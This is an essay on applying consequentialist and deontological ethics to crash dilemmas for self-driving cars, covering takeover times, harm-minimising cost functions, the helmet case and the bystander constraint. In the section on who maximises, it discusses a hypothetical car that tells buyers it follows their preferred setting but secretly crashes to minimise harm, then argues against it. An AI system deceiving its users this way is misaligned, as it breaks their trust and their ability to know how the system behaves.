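# Ethical theories and crash dilemmas for self-driving cars, and whether every car should follow one ethical setting

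## The crash decisions that must be made before the car drives

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate, for part or all of a journey, based on what its sensors detect. Its makers promise fewer crashes than human drivers cause, but they cannot promise that it will never crash. The people who write the software must therefore decide what the car does when it can no longer avoid hitting something. The ethical questions are whom the car may put at risk and who has the right to decide this.

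Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, dates the first papers on the ethics of self-driving car crashes in philosophy and ethics journals to 2014, a few years after legal scholars had started writing about the subject. Real crashes soon made it more urgent. In February 2016 a Google test car ran into a bus in Mountain View, California, and in March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car.

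Much of the literature is about crash dilemmas, situations in which every option open to the car risks serious harm to someone, and the options differ in whom they endanger. If one option endangers nobody, the car should take it, and no ethical theory is needed. If every option endangers the same people, the remaining problem is how to hurt them least, which is a matter of engineering. Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, uses a narrower notion, the trade-off scenario, in which every response kills at least one person and the only choice is who dies. Philosophers and engineers dispute how often either kind of situation arises on real roads.

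### Why stopping or handing over is not always enough

Cars are heavy and fast, and they share the road with pedestrians, cyclists and animals whose movements nobody can fully predict, so even a slow car in clear weather may be unable to stop in time. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes one such collision. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi was travelling at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, on a dry road with a 25 mph limit. A nine-year-old crossed quickly from between two vehicles in a queue. The taxi braked but still hit her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph by the time of impact, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside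 Elementary School*. Braking probably spared the child worse injuries, and nothing in the preliminary report suggests that a better option was available.

The Santa Monica taxi was empty, so there was no human to take the wheel. Even when someone is in the driver's seat, they may not have time to take over. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, wrote that typical accident scenarios require a reaction within one to two seconds, and cited simulator experiments in which drivers who had been reading or napping needed up to 40 seconds to become fully aware of the situation again.

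Later evidence suggests that drivers take over faster than earlier findings implied, but still too slowly to make crash decisions themselves. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. From that data, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means for individual experiments from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The 19.79-second mean overstates how slow drivers are, because that experiment gave them a 60-second countdown and so no reason to hurry. Records from four manufacturers' real cars show faster responses, with means between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

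Even so, at 30 mph a car covers about 36 metres in 2.72 seconds. Some drivers also take much longer than average to take over, and Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices and visual tasks such as reading are associated with longer takeover times. These times run only to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers commonly define as a slight turn of the wheel or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver who gets that far in a second and a half may manage to brake, but these studies do not measure the separate task of judging which of several people to steer towards.

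That leaves the simplest policy, which is to brake hard and stay in lane. It is usually a good one. Under the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, British drivers should travel at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. On fast roads they should keep a gap of at least two seconds from the vehicle in front, at least double that in the wet and up to ten times as much on ice. A car that always drove this way would seldom need any other response, but it occasionally would because, as the same rules warn, pedestrians, especially children, sometimes step out without looking.

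A car also has more control over the gap in front of it than the gap behind. Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that, according to Waymo, a human driver rear-ended a Waymo car in August while it was yielding to a pedestrian. The human driver received a citation for following too closely. Assigning blame is useful to insurers, but it doesn't protect the people in the rear car, or a passenger whose car has a lorry behind it. Lin argues that when another driver is tailgating or the road is wet, steering around an obstacle can be safer than slamming on the brakes.

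It is therefore predictable which groups "brake and stay in lane" will put at risk, though not which individuals. The policy endangers people directly ahead and close behind, as well as the passenger if the obstacle is solid, but largely spares anyone on the pavement or in the next lane. An engineer who adopts it has chosen among these groups, even if nobody thought of it that way. The choice may well be right, but it needs to be justified like any other.

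### A driver's reflex and a designer's policy

People rarely ask a human driver for such a defence. If a driver startled by an animal swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family, Lin thinks a criminal prosecution is unlikely on those facts alone, because the driver acted in a fraction of a second, without forethought or malice. The programmer and the manufacturer do not have that excuse. They have no urgent deadline and can consult colleagues, and Lin thinks they owe the public better decisions than a frightened person makes. A paper in *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) attributes the difference to control, since human drivers have very little of it in an unavoidable accident, while an automated vehicle may have enough to select an outcome.

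Code also differs from a driver's one-time reflex because it runs in every car of the model, and other people can learn of it and adjust. Lin gives the example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a programmer trying to reduce harm would aim the car at that rider. This might be defensible as a single act, but as a standing policy it penalises people for wearing helmets and gives some of them a reason to stop.

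The programmer writes an ethics setting, which is the rule or weighting, fixed before the drive, that a car uses to choose among harmful options. It need not be written in explicitly ethical terms. Lin describes it as part of a cost function, an algorithm that assigns an expected cost to each available manoeuvre and selects the one with the lowest expected cost. Sensors can estimate how likely a collision is, but somebody has to enter the relative cost of striking one person rather than another, because no sensor can measure it.

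### The trolley problem and four families of theory

Philosophers had already studied similar choices. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In a companion case, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the trolley's path. The trolley problem is to explain why people tend to respond very differently to the two cases, although the numbers are the same. Dozens of writers have compared these cases to that of a car that must either hit an obstacle or mount the pavement. Nyholm, who with Jilles Smids had earlier criticised the analogy, urges caution because trolley cases leave out most of what matters in real traffic, set aside who is responsible for the danger, and stipulate outcomes that a programmer could only estimate. Noah Goodall, an early writer on the subject, shares the worry about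 certainty and would move the discussion towards managing risk, but he still values the cases as a stress test for proposed rules, which seems a sensible way to use them.

Most of the proposed rules come from four families of ethical theory. Consequentialists hold that the right choice is the one with the best outcome. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, judge outcomes by overall happiness and suffering. In driving, this usually means reducing expected harm, which is calculated by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding the results for everyone affected.

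Deontologists believe that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they bring better outcomes. Kant held that we must act on principles that could be universal laws and never treat a person merely as a means. A deontologist can therefore object to steering at a bystander even when doing so would save more lives.

Contractualists hold that a rule is justified when the people bound by it would agree to it under fair conditions. Which rule they would agree to depends largely on how one imagines the agreement. Some contractualists argue that people thinking of their own survival would choose to minimise overall harm, while others argue that people who didn't know their place in the crash would choose to protect whoever stood to fare worst.

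Virtue ethicists judge conduct by the character traits it expresses, such as care, courage or justice. Their approach applies more easily to how a car drives in general than to what it does in the last second before impact, and Nyholm finds it hard to derive any crash rule from it.

### One case in two versions

All four families of ethical theory can be applied to one simple imaginary case. A self-driving car carrying one passenger cannot stop in time to avoid a crash. Four pedestrians are in the road ahead, one pedestrian is to the left, and a stalled truck is to the right. In the version where the outcomes are certain, going ahead kills the four pedestrians, going left kills the one, and going right kills the passenger.

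Real software never has that kind of information, so the case also needs a version that uses probabilities. The probabilities below are illustrative and are not based on crash data. In each row, only the people named are in danger.

| Option | Who is in danger | Deaths, certain version | Chance of death, risk version | Expected deaths, risk version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Four pedestrians | 4 | 0.3 each | 1.2 |
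| Left | One pedestrian | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right | The passenger | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

When the outcomes are certain, someone who only counts deaths can rule out going ahead but can't choose between left and right, because each causes one death. Adding risks breaks the tie, because going right then has the lowest expected number of deaths.

By contrast, the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst-placed person is least badly off, can't settle the certain version, because somebody is sure to die whatever the car does. In the risk version it sends the car ahead, where nobody faces a chance of death above 0.3. Going ahead carries three times the expected deaths of going right. If the four pedestrians' chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them dies is about three in four.

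### Which rule is right, and who may decide it

Which crash rule is correct is a separate question from who has the authority to choose it, and an argument that settles one may not settle the other. Even if a philosopher proved that the car ought to go right, it would not follow that a government may compel everyone to ride in cars that do. Plenty of people think it admirable to give a kidney to a stranger but would be appalled by a law requiring it. A government can also have good reason to impose a shared rule without showing that the rule is the best one. A country needs all its drivers on the same side of the road, whether or not left is better than right.

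The literature on authority offers three main answers. The first is to let each user choose the car's ethics setting, often called a "personal ethics setting" (PES). In the case above, the passenger would have decided before setting off whether the car may ever steer into the truck. The second is to impose one "mandatory ethics setting" (MES) on all cars, so that a legislature or regulator would have decided for passenger and pedestrians alike. The third is the no-setting proposal (NES), which holds that cars should have no rule for preferring one human life to another. Such a car could still brake and keep clear of obstacles, but its software would not weigh the four pedestrians against the passenger. Nyholm also raises a compromise between PES and MES, in which users choose within common limits and may, for instance, be more altruistic than the rules demand.

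### How much room to give a cyclist

The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich points out in *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly* that a car's software determines who bears more of the risk before any emergency, when it plans an ordinary path, including the distance it keeps from others.

When a self-driving car overtakes a cyclist on a two-way road, giving the cyclist more room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. In an invented example, a one-metre gap gives the cyclist a 6 in 10 million chance of death and the passenger a 1 in 10 million chance, while a 1.5-metre gap gives each of them a 4 in 10 million chance. An engineer who minimises expected deaths would program the narrower gap, because the two risks add up to 7 in 10 million instead of 8. An engineer who follows the maximin rule would program the wider gap, because it reduces the highest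 risk either person faces from 6 in 10 million to 4.

A deontologist might say that cyclists are owed a minimum gap that cannot be traded for other goals. One candidate is the British guidance, set out in Cycling UK's *Changes to the Highway Code*, that drivers should leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. A car programmed with this as a hard constraint would stay behind the bicycle for as long as the lane was too narrow to leave that gap. A manufacturer that put its own passengers first would let the car pass closer. In the Munich team's simulations, cyclists and other vulnerable road users faced higher risks under such a "selfish" planner than under the team's own ethical one.

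## How consequentialists would program the crash

The engineer who gave the cyclist the narrower gap, because the two risks then added up to less, was already reasoning as a consequentialist. In a crash dilemma the same engineer would have the car take whichever manoeuvre carries the least expected harm:

expected harm = (p₁ × h₁) + (p₂ × h₂) + … + (pₙ × hₙ)

Here p₁ is the first person's chance of harm, h₁ is the size of that harm, and n is the number of people the car could affect. If only deaths count as harm, and each counts as 1, the total is the expected number of deaths. In the risk version of the running case, with its one passenger, five pedestrians and stalled truck, the totals were 1.2 for going straight ahead, 0.8 for turning left and 0.4 for turning right. The car therefore turns right, into the truck, because that option has the lowest total.

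The argument for this rule starts from the premise that everyone's life has equal worth. If so, neither passengers nor people outside the car have a special claim to safety, and only the amount of harm matters. When many cars run the same code, the actual number of deaths also approaches the expected number. If a fleet met the running case a thousand times, turning right would kill about 400 passengers, turning left about 800 pedestrians and going ahead about 1,200. Either alternative to turning right would therefore kill at least 400 more people, which its supporters would have to justify.

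The rule also always gives the car an instruction, which the American lawyer Jeffrey Gurney counts in its favour. In *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), he points out that fixed rules such as "prefer damage to property over injury" do not help when every option is likely to kill someone, whereas a car can always multiply, add and compare.

The case for swerving may rest on a factual mistake. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics and the car's limited knowledge that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Tyres have limited grip, and a car cannot use the same grip both to turn and to slow down. A consequentialist has no reason to reject this argument, since it only changes the probabilities. In the running case, though, going straight would be better than turning right only if hard braking cut each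 of the four pedestrians' chance of death from 0.3 to below 0.1.

### Why the passenger tends to pay

Harm-minimising cars would fairly often turn right, which puts the whole risk on the passenger. The passenger has a seat belt, airbags and a crumple zone for protection, so a crash usually does less harm to a passenger than to an unprotected pedestrian.

A utilitarian car's choice can depend on its speed. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) models a car with one occupant that must hit either a rigid barrier or whoever is in the road. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the utilitarian version hits a lone pedestrian but steers into the barrier to spare two or more. At 16 and 12 metres per second (about 36 and 27 mph), it steers into the barrier to spare even one pedestrian, presumably because the occupant is much more likely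 to survive at those speeds.

A similar shift appears in simulations of ordinary traffic. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. Their planner could minimise the risk to its own car, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The exact figures should be treated with caution because the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the team set by hand how well those vehicles could predict the car's movements.

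The version that considered only other people produced the highest total risk of the three, because it put so much risk on its own car. This result helps show how consequentialism differs from altruism. A harm-minimising car gives its passenger and a stranger equal weight, and it would hit the stranger if that would cause less total harm.

### What the formula leaves open

Two engineers could both program a car to minimise expected harm and still send it in different directions, because they must first decide how to measure harm. Suppose one manoeuvre has a 0.1 chance of killing one person and another is certain to leave three people with a broken leg each. If a broken leg counts as a fiftieth of a death, the three injuries equal 0.06 deaths, which is less than the 0.1 expected deaths from the first manoeuvre, so the car should break the legs. If a broken leg counts as a twentieth of a death,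 the injuries equal 0.15 deaths and the car should risk killing the one person.

Consequentialists face a similar choice between counting lives and counting years of life. Gurney cites figures showing that, when two cars collide, a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Suppose a self-driving car must hit one of two such drivers, and the chance of death is 0.3 for the older and 0.1 for the younger. A car programmed to minimize expected deaths would hit the younger driver. But if the older driver has 15 years left to live and the younger has 60, the expected loss is 4.5 years from hitting the older and 6 from hitting the younger, so a car programmed to minimize lost years would hit the older.

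Gurney points out that utilitarians traditionally value each person the same, which seems to favour counting lives. But personal traits still enter the calculation, because age and sex affect a person's chance of surviving. In the same figures, a woman is 28 per cent more likely to die than a man of similar age. Gurney expects that a car that used such facts would disturb most people. The code of ethics of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, also forbids its members to discriminate by age or gender.

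Weighing property against lives also poses a problem. When Gurney wrote, US agencies valued a human life at between $6.1 million and $9.1 million, while a Boeing 787 sold for $116 million on average. A car that converted everything into dollars would kill a person rather than destroy the airliner. It would even kill a person to avoid a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, since the expected loss would be $11.6 million.

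A consistent consequentialist needs some exchange rate between harm to people and damage to property, however distasteful. Gurney describes a car that must choose between a 90 per cent chance of doing $400,000 of damage and a 0.00001 per cent chance of severely injuring someone. A car that always puts people first would accept an expected loss of $360,000 to avoid a risk worth less than a dollar, even if the injury is valued as highly as a death. When a death is nearly certain, though, the consequentialist should probably set the rate far above the agencies' figures.

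A harm-minimising car gives no weight to blame in itself. In another of Gurney's examples, a carload of drunk students pulls out on a bridge to overtake an SUV with one person in it, and meets a self-driving car coming the other way. The harm-minimising car would hit the SUV, sparing the students who caused the emergency. Consequentialists can count blame only through its effects, for example if sparing reckless drivers led more people to drive recklessly. They can also fairly point out that a vehicle at fault may carry innocent passengers. In Gurney's case of a school bus with a drowsy driver, the driver is to blame, but most of the people who would die in a collision are children.

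Even averaging risks instead of adding them can go wrong. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) includes a "Bayes principle", under which the car minimises the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. If the engineer counts all six people in the running case each time, the averages are 0.2 for ahead, 0.13 for left and 0.07 for right, and the car still turns right. If the engineer counts only the people each manoeuvre endangers, the averages are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4. The car then drives straight at the four pedestrians, because dividing by a larger number of people lowers the average.

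Engineers seldom rely on total risk alone. The planner in that paper also penalises unequal risks and severe worst cases. Geisslinger and colleagues in Munich likewise combine low overall risk with equal treatment and priority for the worst-off.

### The two motorcyclists

The best-known problem for harm minimisation is the case of the two motorcyclists, which Nyholm credits to Noah Goodall. Consequentialists can accept Lin's point about discouraging helmets and reply that choosing a good rule means counting the incentives it creates.

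According to figures Gurney cites, a helmet reduces a rider's risk of death by at least 22 per cent. Suppose the collision would kill an unhelmeted rider with a probability of 0.50 and a helmeted one with a probability of 0.39. Hitting the helmeted rider instead of the unhelmeted one would then reduce expected deaths by 0.11 per collision.

Now suppose that a few riders learn of the policy and stop wearing helmets. Each time one of them has an ordinary crash of the same severity, the missing helmet adds 0.11 expected deaths. The policy therefore does more harm than good once these riders have more such crashes than there are dilemmas of this kind. If each year self-driving cars met ten such dilemmas and riders who now wear helmets had 50,000 comparable crashes, just one in 5,000 of those riders giving up helmets would cancel the gain.

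Even that many riders might not give up their helmets. Gurney doubts that fear of self-driving cars would change many people's habits. Most crashes will still involve human drivers for some time, and in those a helmet only helps. Riding without one is also not a reliable way to avoid being the target, since the other rider may not be wearing one either. A rider who understood the numbers above would keep the helmet on, because it would count against them in ten crashes and help them in thousands. But people often misjudge rare and frightening risks, so one in 5,000 might still stop wearing a helmet.

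So the incentive reply probably succeeds as a reason not to target helmets. It is less convincing as an account of what is wrong with doing so. If every rider ignored the policy, or if the manufacturer managed to keep it secret, the incentive would disappear and the consequentialist would have to aim at the helmet after all. Most people, I suspect, would still

 think that the careful rider had a complaint.

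A less harmful solution is to leave helmets out of the calculation. A car that chose between the riders at random would cause 0.445 expected deaths per dilemma, only 0.055 more than one that aimed at the rider with the helmet, and every rider would still be safer wearing a helmet. Gurney rejects random choice for crash decisions in general, mainly because society has time to plan these decisions and would not forgive a car that randomly hit a pram instead of a shopping trolley. That objection is much weaker when the choice is between two adults on motorcycles.

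### Judging a crash and judging a policy

Consequentialists disagree about the helmet case because they evaluate different things. Act utilitarians judge each action by its own results. Rule utilitarians judge an action by whether it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. In Gurney's analysis, an act-utilitarian car hits the helmeted rider, while a rule-utilitarian car protects that rider to encourage helmet use.

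Act and rule utilitarians also differ over traffic law. On a long, flat, empty road with a 45 mph limit, Gurney's act-utilitarian car would speed whenever speeding did more good than harm. A rule utilitarian would keep to the limit, on the grounds that traffic laws generally do good and that unpunished law-breaking encourages more of it.

For software, the contrast is less sharp than these labels suggest. A programmer performs one act, releasing code that will run in thousands of crashes, and the results of that act include whatever riders, buyers and other drivers do once they learn about it. An act utilitarian programmer must therefore count the harm from abandoned helmets too. Designers still have to decide whether the car should calculate afresh in each emergency or follow simpler rules tested in advance. Calculating afresh lets the car respond to unusual facts, but it also gives the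 car more ways to go wrong. Gurney worries that a computer may fail to pick out the relevant facts in time to act on them.

Act and rule utilitarians sometimes give the same instruction for different reasons. In the tunnel case, which Gurney takes from Jason Millar, a child trips in front of a narrow tunnel, and the car must either kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Gurney's act utilitarian would program the car to hit the child because one person dies either way and swerving also wrecks the car. His rule utilitarian would do the same because few people would buy a car that might sacrifice them or their families, and every unsold self-driving car leaves a more dangerous human driver on the road.

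### When protecting passengers might save more lives

Nyholm suggests that a clever utilitarian might recommend cars that save their owners, if this persuaded enough people to give up ordinary cars that deaths fell overall. He offers this as a correction to Gurney, but Gurney's rule utilitarian had already allowed for it. A researcher quoted by Science News also predicts that accidents would fall even if every driverless car protected its passengers, since such cars "won't speed, won't drive drunk and won't text while driving".

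Whether the bargain pays depends on four quantities. Let g be the number of lives saved each year when a million harm-minimising self-driving cars replace a million human-driven ones. Let e be the number of extra deaths each year, per million cars, when self-driving cars protect their passengers instead. Finally, let P be the number of self-driving cars, in millions, that people would use if the cars protected passengers, and M the number they would use if the cars minimised harm. Faster adoption adds P − M million cars, each million of which saves g lives, but all P million cause the extra deaths. Allowing protection saves lives overall only if

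g × (P − M) > e × P

Suppose human-driven cars kill 100 people per million cars a year and harm-minimising ones kill 40, so g is 60. Suppose too that people would use 5 million protective cars but only 3 million harm-minimising ones. The additional 2 million cars would save 60 × 2 = 120 lives a year, while the protective setting would cause 5e extra deaths. Protective cars would therefore save more lives overall as long as e is below 120 / 5 = 24.

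In the running case, a passenger-protecting car would turn left instead of right, which adds 0.4 expected deaths. A million cars would have to meet 60 such dilemmas a year to cause 24 extra deaths. If they met two or three, e would be about 1, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on how many buyers the harm-minimising setting put off. All the figures below are illustrative and use g = 60, e = 1 and P = 5 million.

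| Harm-minimising cars in use (M) | Lives saved by faster adoption | Extra deaths in dilemmas | Net lives saved by allowing protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 120 | 5 | 115 |
| 4.95 million | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 5 million | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The argument depends on how many buyers the setting deters, and it fails if the setting deters hardly any. In a survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ethical dilemma on four wheels* (2016), 50 per cent said they were likely to buy a car that put passengers first, against 19 per cent for one that saved the most lives. But Krügel and colleagues found in a representative German survey that people would accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. The argument also assumes that individuals buy the cars. A company that runs driverless taxis chooses the software for its whole fleet, and its customers may care more about the fare than the crash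 setting.

Even at its strongest, this argument supports only a temporary concession. As human-driven cars disappear, M catches up with P and the extra deaths no longer bring any benefit. A consequentialist regulator who allowed protective settings should therefore set a date to review them. Before allowing them, the regulator should check whether subsidies or cheaper insurance could get people to buy harm-minimising cars just as quickly.

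A regulator could also make a partial concession by letting cars count a passenger's life as more than one life, up to a limit. In the running case, turning right scores 0.4 times that weight, so the car still turns right if the weight is below 2 and turns left if it is above 2. Gurney's rule utilitarian seems to want something like this. He favours the occupant in the tunnel, where it is one life against one, but sends the car off a bridge to spare a bus full of children.

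### Who is doing the maximising?

Nyholm asks whether the agent who should maximise happiness is the car, its designer or the regulator. The answer matters because each has different options. The car can only choose among manoeuvres, and in the running case it does best by turning right. If it could also influence buyers, Nyholm suggests, its best plan might be to tell people that it follows whatever setting they prefer and then crash in the way that minimises harm. The lie would probably be exposed. When Gurney wrote, Nevada and California already required self-driving cars to store sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, and the loss of trust after one well-publicised investigation could do more harm than the deception had prevented.

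A manufacturer can't control what its competitors sell. If it alone offered harm-minimising cars, customers might go to a rival, so even a manufacturer that cared only about saving lives might decide to protect its passengers. Gurney also expects commercial pressure to push manufacturers towards protecting passengers, and he thinks fear of lawsuits distorts their choices too. In one case, a human driver is about to run over five people, and the car could take control and swerve into one person instead. On Gurney's reading of US law, the manufacturer is not responsible for the five deaths if the car does nothing, but may be responsible for the one death if it intervenes, so a manufacturer that minimised its own liability would let the five die.

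A regulator can set one rule for all manufacturers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) describe regulation as a typical remedy when people praise self-sacrificing cars but do not want to own one, and compare it to requiring vaccinations before children start school. Supporters of a mandatory setting see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each buyer's self-protection leaves everyone less safe. But a rule that covers only self-driving cars leaves people free to keep driving themselves, so calculating the rule's effect on adoption matters most to the regulator.

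Gurney would have the government set a few firm priorities, such as choosing property damage over injury and one death over two, and tell cars to minimise expected harm in cases those priorities do not settle. He expects governments and manufacturers to work out the exact programming together. Manufacturers know far more than regulators do about what their cars can detect and do, so a regulator who wants the fewest deaths would need manufacturers to share their crash data as well as comply with the rules.

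## How deontologists would program the crash

Deontologists would limit what a car's software may do to people before anyone compares manoeuvres by the number of deaths. They think the number of deaths is not all that matters, because a person may have a complaint about how a car came to hit them even if every other manoeuvre would have killed more people.

Deontologists have suggested at least four limits on what the car may do. The means principle forbids using one person merely as a tool for others. Read narrowly, it rules out none of the three manoeuvres in the running case. Those who hold that killing is worse than letting die would send the car straight ahead, into the four pedestrians, if staying on course counted as letting them die. The bystander constraint forbids redirecting a threat onto someone uninvolved, which rules out going left if the pedestrian there is on the pavement.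 A principle of equal standing forbids favouring the passenger or anyone else, but leaves open how to choose among people who matter equally.

### Using a person and harming one

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, the philosopher Fiona Woollard suggests that it may matter morally whether an agent strictly intends a harm or merely causes it as a side effect. The means principle depends on that difference, and a simple test for it is whether the plan would still work if the victim had never been there.

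Someone can save five people by pushing one person into a trolley's path, or by diverting the trolley onto a side track where it kills one person. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve points out that both acts kill one and save five, so the difference between killing and letting die cannot explain why most people judge them differently. The means principle can explain it, because the first plan needs the victim's body to stop the trolley, while the second would work even better if the side track were empty.

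In the running case, the car goes left to avoid the four pedestrians. It would still miss them if nobody were standing on the left, so the death of the pedestrian there is a side effect. If the car goes right, the passenger's death is also a side effect, because an empty car would miss the four just as well.

A car could still use a person as a means of protecting its passenger. Suppose it is about to hit a wall and steers towards a pedestrian because a body would soften the impact for the passenger. This plan works only if the pedestrian is there. Engineers are unlikely to write such a rule on purpose, but a cost function that gave the passenger's safety enough weight could produce the same manoeuvre. The means principle gives engineers a reason to look for such manoeuvres and block them.

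Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, reads the principle much more broadly. He holds that we treat people merely as means when they have not agreed to our plan and we cannot reasonably presume that they would. A customer can use a delivery driver to get a pizza, because the driver also uses the customer to earn a wage. But the customer cannot presume that the driver would agree to be run over to keep the customer's car from hitting a truck. Bracanović applies the same objection to rules chosen by the state. He argues that even a committee of experts who could freeze time before each crash and debate whom to sacrifice would treat the people affected merely as means unless it consulted them.

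His comparison with a castaway who kills a sleeping companion for food shows the flaw in this reading. The castaway needs the companion's body, whereas a swerve would usually work just as well if nobody were in its path. The swerve may well be wrong because the person it hits did not consent, but then the wrong is injuring someone who did not accept the risk, and calling it "use" explains nothing further.

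A consent test also rules out too much. Neither the four pedestrians ahead nor the one on the left has agreed to be hit. Only the passenger might have agreed, by getting into a car with a known setting, so the test, applied consistently, would send the car to the right. Bracanović concludes instead that cars should have no rule for choosing between lives, and he cites a German ethics commission that also rejects offsetting one life against another.

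### Whether staying on course is an act

Many people feel that a car that stays on course only lets the four pedestrians die, whereas a car that swerves kills someone. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* uses two cases to show why that might matter. In both, Bob has a venomous snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and he can get past only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped below. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then reach hospital too late to survive.

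Bob and Victor have the same amount to lose in both cases, yet it seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder and permissible for him to drive on. Woollard explains this difference by tracing how each death comes about. In the first case, Bob pushes the boulder, which rolls down the slope and crushes Victor, so an unbroken chain of events connects Bob's action to the death. In the second, Bob's only link to the death is that his car was not in the way.

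Going ahead and hitting four people looks like killing, just as swerving does. Unlike a boulder that somebody else set rolling, a self-driving car is driven forward by its own software, and an unbroken chain leads from there to the collision. This is still true if the car is described as merely failing to brake or steer away. On Woollard's account, something that does not happen can be part of the chain if everyone takes it for granted that it will, and people take it for granted that a car will try not to hit them.

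Philippa Foot, who introduced the trolley problem, reached a similar result for her version, in which the trolley's driver has to choose. According to Hübner and White's *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018), Foot thought the driver had a duty not to injure the people on either track and should therefore hit as few as possible. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, who would let five people die by doing nothing. Hübner and White think the designer of a crash algorithm is arguably closer to Thomson's bystander than to Foot's driver.

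That comparison is hard to accept because the bystander comes across a danger that other people created. The designer wrote the code that drives the car and helped put it on the road, so they are partly responsible for the danger, much as a driver is.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm can still apply to settings chosen in advance, even though someone had to choose both "stay on course" and "swerve". If I set my garden sprinkler so that it floods my neighbour's cellar, I have done harm, but if it does not reach my neighbour's dying hedge, I have only failed to help. The distinction does not apply in the running case because the car itself is the threat whichever way it goes.

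The distinction between killing people and allowing them to die matters when the danger doesn't come from the car's own driving, as in Gurney's case of a human driver who is about to run over five people. If the car leaves the human in charge, it allows five deaths, but if it takes over and swerves, it kills one person who was safe. A deontologist can consistently tell the car not to take over here, but to hit as few people as possible when it is the one driving.

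Even so, a car may have less freedom than Bob not to help. Woollard argues that we need both protection from harm and some permission not to help others, because otherwise nothing, not even our bodies, would truly belong to us. Victor's claim to his body is just as strong when a machine threatens it. But an empty taxi has no life to protect. If it could save Victor by blocking the boulder, only the owner's interest in keeping the taxi undamaged would weigh against saving him.

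Woollard therefore warns against simply transferring the distinction from people to cars. How it applies depends on how we understand a car's behaviour, what kinds of cars manufacturers build, and what society expects of their makers and owners. For example, if regulators licensed cars only on condition that they shielded people from nearby hazards, a car that drove past Victor would no longer be like Bob. Society may have to settle some of these expectations before philosophers can say which failures count as harm.

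In the running case, though, all three manoeuvres seem clearly to be killings, so the view that killing is worse than letting die gives the car no reason to go straight. If the car must kill as few people as possible, as Foot's view implies, that still doesn't settle whether it should go left or right.

### Bystanders and people already in traffic

The bystander constraint can break the tie. Hübner and White would let a car minimise harm among the people involved in an impending crash, but not draw in anyone else, even to reduce the number of deaths. The car could not drive into a pedestrian on the pavement, or into a roadside café, to save its occupants or people in other cars.

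They support this with John Harris's thought experiment of a survival lottery. Everyone in a society gets a number, and whenever two or more patients need organs, a computer picks a healthy person at random for doctors to kill. The scheme would save more lives than it took and so improve everyone's chances of survival, yet most people find it unacceptable. Self-interest under uncertainty therefore can't be enough to justify a rule for killing people. It also gives no reason to protect bystanders in particular, since any of us might be one of the people the car could save by hitting a bystander.

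Foot offered one explanation of why such schemes are wrong. If one patient needs the whole supply of a drug that could save five others, a doctor may give it to the five, but the doctor may not kill one patient to give his organs to five. In the drug case, the doctor is choosing whom to help, and each patient has only a positive right to assistance. In the organ case, the doctor violates one person's negative right not to be injured to help the rest.

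Applying this to cars gives the first of Hübner and White's two definitions of "involved". On the rights reading, people are involved if the crash would harm them when the car takes no action, and uninvolved otherwise. The second definition draws on Thomson, who held that people can have stronger or weaker claims not to be killed. In her example, a trolley is heading for five railway workers who knew about the danger and received extra pay for it. On the only other track is a picnicker whom the mayor invited there with a promise of safety. Thomson thinks that if the mayor has to decide, the mayor should let the five die.

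On the claims reading, people are involved if they entered traffic voluntarily and should know its risks. They are uninvolved if they gain nothing from self-driving cars and could reasonably expect to be safe where they were. If the pedestrian on the left in the running case is on the pavement, then on either reading the car may not go left.

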